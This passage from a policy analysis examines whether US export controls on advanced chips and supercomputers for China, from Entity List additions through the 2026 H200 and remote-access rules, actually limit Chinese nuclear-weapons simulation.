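In September, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added the chip designer Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and related companies for supporting military modernisation. It also added two developers of engineering software because they had important customers in China's military industry. BIS again did not mention nuclear weapons. A further round on 8 October 2025 added 29 entries, 19 of them in China. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool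 to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, found no further additions between then and 26 June 2026. From 2018 to 2024, BIS had made additions every 35 days on average.

Broader reasons for listing, such as military modernisation, are easier to support. Sugon's military customers were publicly documented, whereas BIS gave no public evidence for its belief about Tianhe-2. But listing an organisation for military modernisation is not evidence that it works on nuclear weapons, so the growing number of listed Chinese computing organisations should not count as evidence for the nuclear claim.

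### What listed organisations still bought

In January 2023, The Wall Street Journal published the best public test of whether the CAEP listing was working. Its reporters reviewed procurement documents and found that CAEP had obtained American chips, including Intel and Nvidia products, at least a dozen times in two and a half years. CAEP bought them from resellers in China. Many went to a laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, a broad field that includes modelling nuclear explosions. The reporters also found at least 34 CAEP papers from the previous decade that mentioned using American chips. Nuclear experts told them that the research in at least seven of those papers could help maintain a nuclear stockpile.

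The Journal's findings are strong evidence that the listing did not keep common American chips away from China's nuclear-weapons organisation. The law covered these sales, but American inspectors have little ability to police a Chinese shop selling a boxed processor to a Chinese laboratory. The findings are weaker evidence that the chips were used for weapons work. The Journal counted purchases, and a dozen purchases may amount to very few chips compared with the 80,000 in Tianhe-2. Published papers describe work that CAEP was willing to make public, and fluid dynamics has many uses besides warheads. The seven papers most closely tied to nuclear weapons show that the research could be useful to a stockpile programme, but not that such a programme used it.

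The Jinan centre's 2026 purchase is a much smaller matter. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes a Chinese government procurement notice of 17 June. A company in Tianjin won a contract worth 148,500 yuan, about $22,000, to supply "one batch" of Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop AI computers. The standard RTX 5090 needs a licence for any buyer in China, but Nvidia also makes versions for the Chinese market, and the notice does not specify which the centre ordered. The DGX Spark is on general sale in China. Because the centre is listed, a seller needs a licence to supply it with either product.

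The notice records a contract award but does not prove delivery. At that price the batch can have contained only a handful of devices, and the project title refers to AI workstations for an "edge intelligent computing" team. The RTX 5090 is also poorly suited to weapons physics, because it performs 64-bit arithmetic at only 1/64 of its 32-bit speed. The purchase suggests that a listed centre can shop openly for American products five years after its listing, but it has no visible connection with nuclear weapons.

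A buyer can use computing time abroad without importing any hardware. In January 2026 there were claims that Chinese users had access to supercomputers at American academic institutions. Linking such access to weapons work would require knowing who the users were and what programs they ran.

### The rule on affiliates

Before September 2025, the list covered only the organisations it named, so a subsidiary with a different name could buy freely until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) discovered it. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* automatically extended the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together own 50 per cent or more, such as one in which two listed organisations each own a quarter. Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that the rule reached 20,000 companies in China alone.

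China retaliated against the rule, and after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, the United States suspended it for a year from 10 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. On the day the extension took effect, China announced that it would suspend its own export controls on 16 American organisations for another two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) links that decision to the latest round of trade talks.

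If the rule returns, it will cover any company that is at least half owned by CAEP, so BIS will not have to spend years finding each one. It will not automatically cover organisations that CAEP runs but does not own, or independent resellers like those that supplied CAEP with Intel and Nvidia chips.

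## Nuclear simulation in the AI-chip rules, October 2022 to November 2026

On 7 October 2022 BIS extended its computing controls from named Chinese organisations to the whole of China, so sellers needed a licence to send an advanced chip to any buyer there, including a hospital or a games company. BIS gave nuclear weapons as one of several reasons. In later rules, officials increasingly justified the controls by what China might do with AI.

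### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) required a licence for individual chips that met two conditions. The chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and its speed (in trillions of operations per second) multiplied by the bit length of the numbers had to be at least 4,800. The bureau's examples of chips that reach 4,800 were one that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip could work at several bit lengths, the highest product counted. Computers containing such chips also needed a licence, and officials would presume denial for most applications.

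The rule also introduced an end-use control on supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). Sellers needed a licence for many slower chips and computers if they knew the items would go into such a machine in China, or would help someone build, run or repair one. The control applied whatever programs the machine ran, in a weather centre as well as a weapons laboratory, so officials no longer had to find out what it was calculating. BIS expected the chip controls to produce 1,600 extra licence applications a year, and the supercomputer control only five.

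Many supercomputer parts that depend on American technology are made outside the United States. BIS therefore used foreign direct product rules, which extend US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. It wrote one for advanced chips going to China and another for items going into Chinese supercomputers. It also expanded an existing rule to cover more foreign-made goods when the customer was one of 28 organisations already on the Entity List. These included NUDT, seven national supercomputing centres, Sugon and Phytium, and surveillance companies such as Dahua and Megvii. CAEP was not among the 28. BIS had chosen from organisations listed between 2015 and 2021, and CAEP's entry is older. The two new rules still covered advanced chips and supercomputer parts going to CAEP.

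Finally, BIS restricted what "US persons" (American citizens, residents and companies) could do for Chinese chip factories. From 12 October they needed a licence to ship equipment to a factory that made advanced chips, arrange such a shipment or service the equipment, even if the equipment was foreign and outside the EAR. The restriction covered factories making processors at the 16/14-nanometre generation or beyond, or the denser kinds of memory chip.

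### What the nuclear reason supported

BIS wrote in the rule's introduction that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers "to improve calculations in weapons design and testing", including for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also listed military planning, electronic warfare, signals intelligence and mass surveillance. In 2015 BIS had said it believed Tianhe-2 was used for nuclear work, whereas it now stated nuclear use as a fact. The earlier cases it cited, however, came from its own Entity List notices. BIS also cited a US intelligence assessment of April 2021, which expected China to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. That forecast is a reason to worry about Chinese warheads, but it is not evidence that China needed American chips to design them.

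The chip controls did not depend on the nuclear claim, and officials could have kept the same licence requirement without mentioning nuclear weapons in the introduction. BIS imposed the controls for "regional stability", a category broad enough to cover military modernisation and human rights. The same control list has a separate category for nuclear nonproliferation, which BIS applies to technology for certain other electronics but did not apply to these chips.

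The limits on US persons relied much more on weapons programmes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the government to control Americans' activities related to nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and a few other subjects, such as foreign military intelligence. The list BIS gave does not include general military modernisation or AI. Earlier limits had usually applied only to people who knew they were contributing to such a programme. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made this hard to know, so Americans should need a licence even when they could not determine the final use. To connect chip factories with weapons, it cited the "data volumes and computational loads necessary to model nuclear explosions" and missile simulations.

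The nuclear reason thus mattered most legally where the link to a weapon was most remote. An American engineer might service a machine in a chip factory, the factory's chips might go into a computer, and a weapons laboratory might run a simulation on that computer. BIS did not have to show that any particular factory supplied CAEP.

### Old thresholds and modern chips

The Cox Report's figure for a full three-dimensional weapon model is a million MTOPS, or about a trillion operations per second. According to Nvidia's data sheet, the A100, an AI chip released in 2020, can perform 9.7 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or 19.5 trillion with its special circuits for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). On paper, a single A100 is therefore about ten times as fast as the machine the Cox committee had in mind.

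The 2022 supercomputer threshold is 100 petaflops, 100,000 times the Cox figure. A buyer would need about 10,300 A100s to reach it, or half as many if the work could use the chips' matrix circuits. The old and new measures count operations slightly differently, but the difference is negligible for gaps this large. China had already reached the threshold in 2018 with Tianhe-2A.

The chip threshold measures something else. The A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and its score is

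312 × 16 = 4,992,

just above the limit of 4,800. For 64-bit arithmetic the score is

9.7 × 64 = 621,

or 1,248 with the matrix circuits. The A100 needed a licence because of its speed at AI arithmetic. A chip with the same 64-bit speed and no circuits for AI would have scored far below the limit.

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which matched the A100's arithmetic speed at every precision but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The A800 was as good as the A100 for a simulation small enough to fit on one chip, and was at a disadvantage only when many chips had to share a job.

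The supercomputer definition is closer to the nuclear concern because it counts 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic and ignores 16-bit. Adjusted peak performance, the 64-bit measure that replaced MTOPS in 2006 and still applies to whole computers, is also closer. But BIS was relaxing the limit on that measure, the one best suited to physics simulation, while it introduced a strict new measure suited to AI. According to a comment that BIS published with its 2023 rule, the limit had risen from 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006 to 29 and would soon be 70. One A100 scores at most 0.9 × 19.5, or about 18.

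### Do weapons laboratories need the faster chips?

Weapons laboratories have worked with far less computing power than these rules address. In 2005 the French military programme was preparing to use 60 teraflops to guarantee warheads without tests. Six A100s match that speed on paper, and a control on large shipments would be unlikely to stop a laboratory that needed so few chips. However, France had its own test data to check its programs against.

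Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a related argument in a CNN interview in July 2025. He said that China's armed forces did not need Nvidia's chips, because Chinese engineers had already built plenty of supercomputers, and would not want to rely on American technology that Washington could cut off. Huang has a commercial interest, but China's home-made exascale machines support his point about capacity. His point about reliance is weaker, because CAEP went on buying American chips after China had built fast computers with its own processors.

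The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already answered a version of this argument in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A commenter had objected that China's military systems mainly use older chips made in China. BIS conceded that this may be true of some weapons, but maintained that advanced chips were "critical" for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers China uses to design more advanced weapons of mass destruction. The distinction is sound, because designing a warhead can take a powerful computer even if the warhead's own electronics are very simple. BIS did not estimate how much computing such design work takes or how much China already had.

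The best evidence that more speed still helps is what the American laboratories buy. Livermore's El Capitan contains more than 43,000 AMD processors closely related to the company's AI chips. In October 2025 Los Alamos chose Nvidia's next generation of AI chips for Mission, a classified machine planned for 2027. These laboratories must vouch for an ageing stockpile to demanding standards, so small gains in detail may be worth the money to them. Their purchases do not show that China could not maintain or improve its warheads on slower machines.

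AI is now a tool for simulation. Researchers can train a neural network on the results of many full simulations, then use it to estimate the outcome of a new case in a fraction of the time. Brian Spears and colleagues at Livermore reported a civilian example in *Science* in August 2025. Their model had predicted a 74 per cent chance that a fusion experiment in December 2022 would reach ignition, the point at which the fuel releases more energy than the lasers deliver, and the experiment succeeded.

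Work of this kind can use the low-precision arithmetic that the chip threshold measures, so the threshold has some relevance to nuclear simulation. However, a network trained on simulations also learns their errors, and the Livermore team corrected its model with data from earlier experiments. AI could let Chinese designers examine more cases in less time, but it cannot give them more nuclear tests to check the results against.

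### How the stated reasons changed

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its chip measure with total processing performance (TPP), after companies complained that it had never defined an "operation". Like the old measure, TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, and the A100 still scores 4,992. BIS named weapons of mass destruction at the start of its explanation, but mentioned nuclear weapons only later, when it restated the reasons for the 2022 rule in reply to a commenter. It also added a second concern, that China could train AI models on the chips and use the models to improve weapons design. In 2022 BIS had mostly described AI as an aid to military planning, autonomous systems and surveillance, and had linked nuclear weapons to calculation.

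Two more rules followed in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. One of them, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some AI models. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the aim as keeping advanced AI from "malicious actors". A White House fact sheet warned that powerful AI systems could help people develop weapons of mass destruction. The danger was now the trained model, which can help a weapons programme without simulating an explosion. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

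The other rule told chip factories how to check their customers. The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the rule's purposes as national security and help with compliance.

#### The H200 rule of January 2026

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed the controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips exported from the United States to China, including Nvidia's H200. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. For each product, the total TPP exported to China may not exceed half the total shipped to American customers. BIS justified the change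 by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and did not mention nuclear weapons in its explanation.

An applicant for an export license must confirm that the chips are not for a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use, and that no military user will have remote access to them. Like earlier end-use controls, this requirement is hard to verify. An independent American laboratory must test the chips' speed before export, but no laboratory test can establish what a Chinese customer will run on them. BIS committed to routinely checking relevant parts of the certifications but did not specify how.

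The TPP limit also ranks chips in an odd order if the concern is physics simulation. The 64-bit speeds below are the manufacturers' figures and exclude the matrix circuits.

| Chip | 64-bit speed (teraflops) | TPP | Licence review for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 9.7 | 4,992 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 34 | about 15,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 81.7 | about 20,900 | Case by case |
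| Nvidia B300 | about 1.3 | above 50,000 | Presumption of denial |

The MI325X, which BIS named as an example of a chip that could qualify, is more than eight times as fast as the A100 at 64-bit arithmetic. The B300, which remains under a presumption of denial, is slower than the A100 at 64-bit arithmetic because Nvidia gave up most of that capacity to make room for AI arithmetic. Treating the B300 more strictly than the MI325X makes sense if the aim is to limit China's AI training, but makes little sense as a limit on conventional nuclear simulation.

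#### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad without importing a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing capacity was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A commenter warned in 2023 that this would let China move its supercomputing work to other countries, and BIS replied that it shared the concern. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

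Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP, added up across a data centre or several linked ones. The same TPP can represent very different amounts of physics computing. A Chinese company renting chips would reach the threshold with about 2,400 A100s, which have a combined 64-bit speed of 23 petaflops; about 570 MI325Xs, which have 47 petaflops; or little more than 200 B300s, which have only about 0.3 petaflops. Even 0.3 petaflops is about 300 times the Cox Report's estimate of what a full weapon model needed.

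The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the restrictions would make it harder for companies from countries of concern "to train advanced SI models". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order has substituted for AI in official documents. BIS still listed weapons of mass destruction among the dangers, along with cyber-espionage and disinformation, but as weapons that an advanced model might help to develop. It did not single out nuclear weapons. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies because it considered them less of a threat. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the only reason it gave for the rule was to stop companies getting round the existing controls.

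The dispute in Washington is now mostly about smuggling and the AI race. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had probably learned around 2025 that some Nvidia chips might be reaching China illegally. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of diverting them, but he gave no number. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) welcomed the November rule and argued for tighter controls to preserve the American lead in AI. He also wanted investigators to establish exactly how many chips went to which data centres. Officials would need that information, and the names of the final users, to know whether any of them had reached a weapons laboratory.
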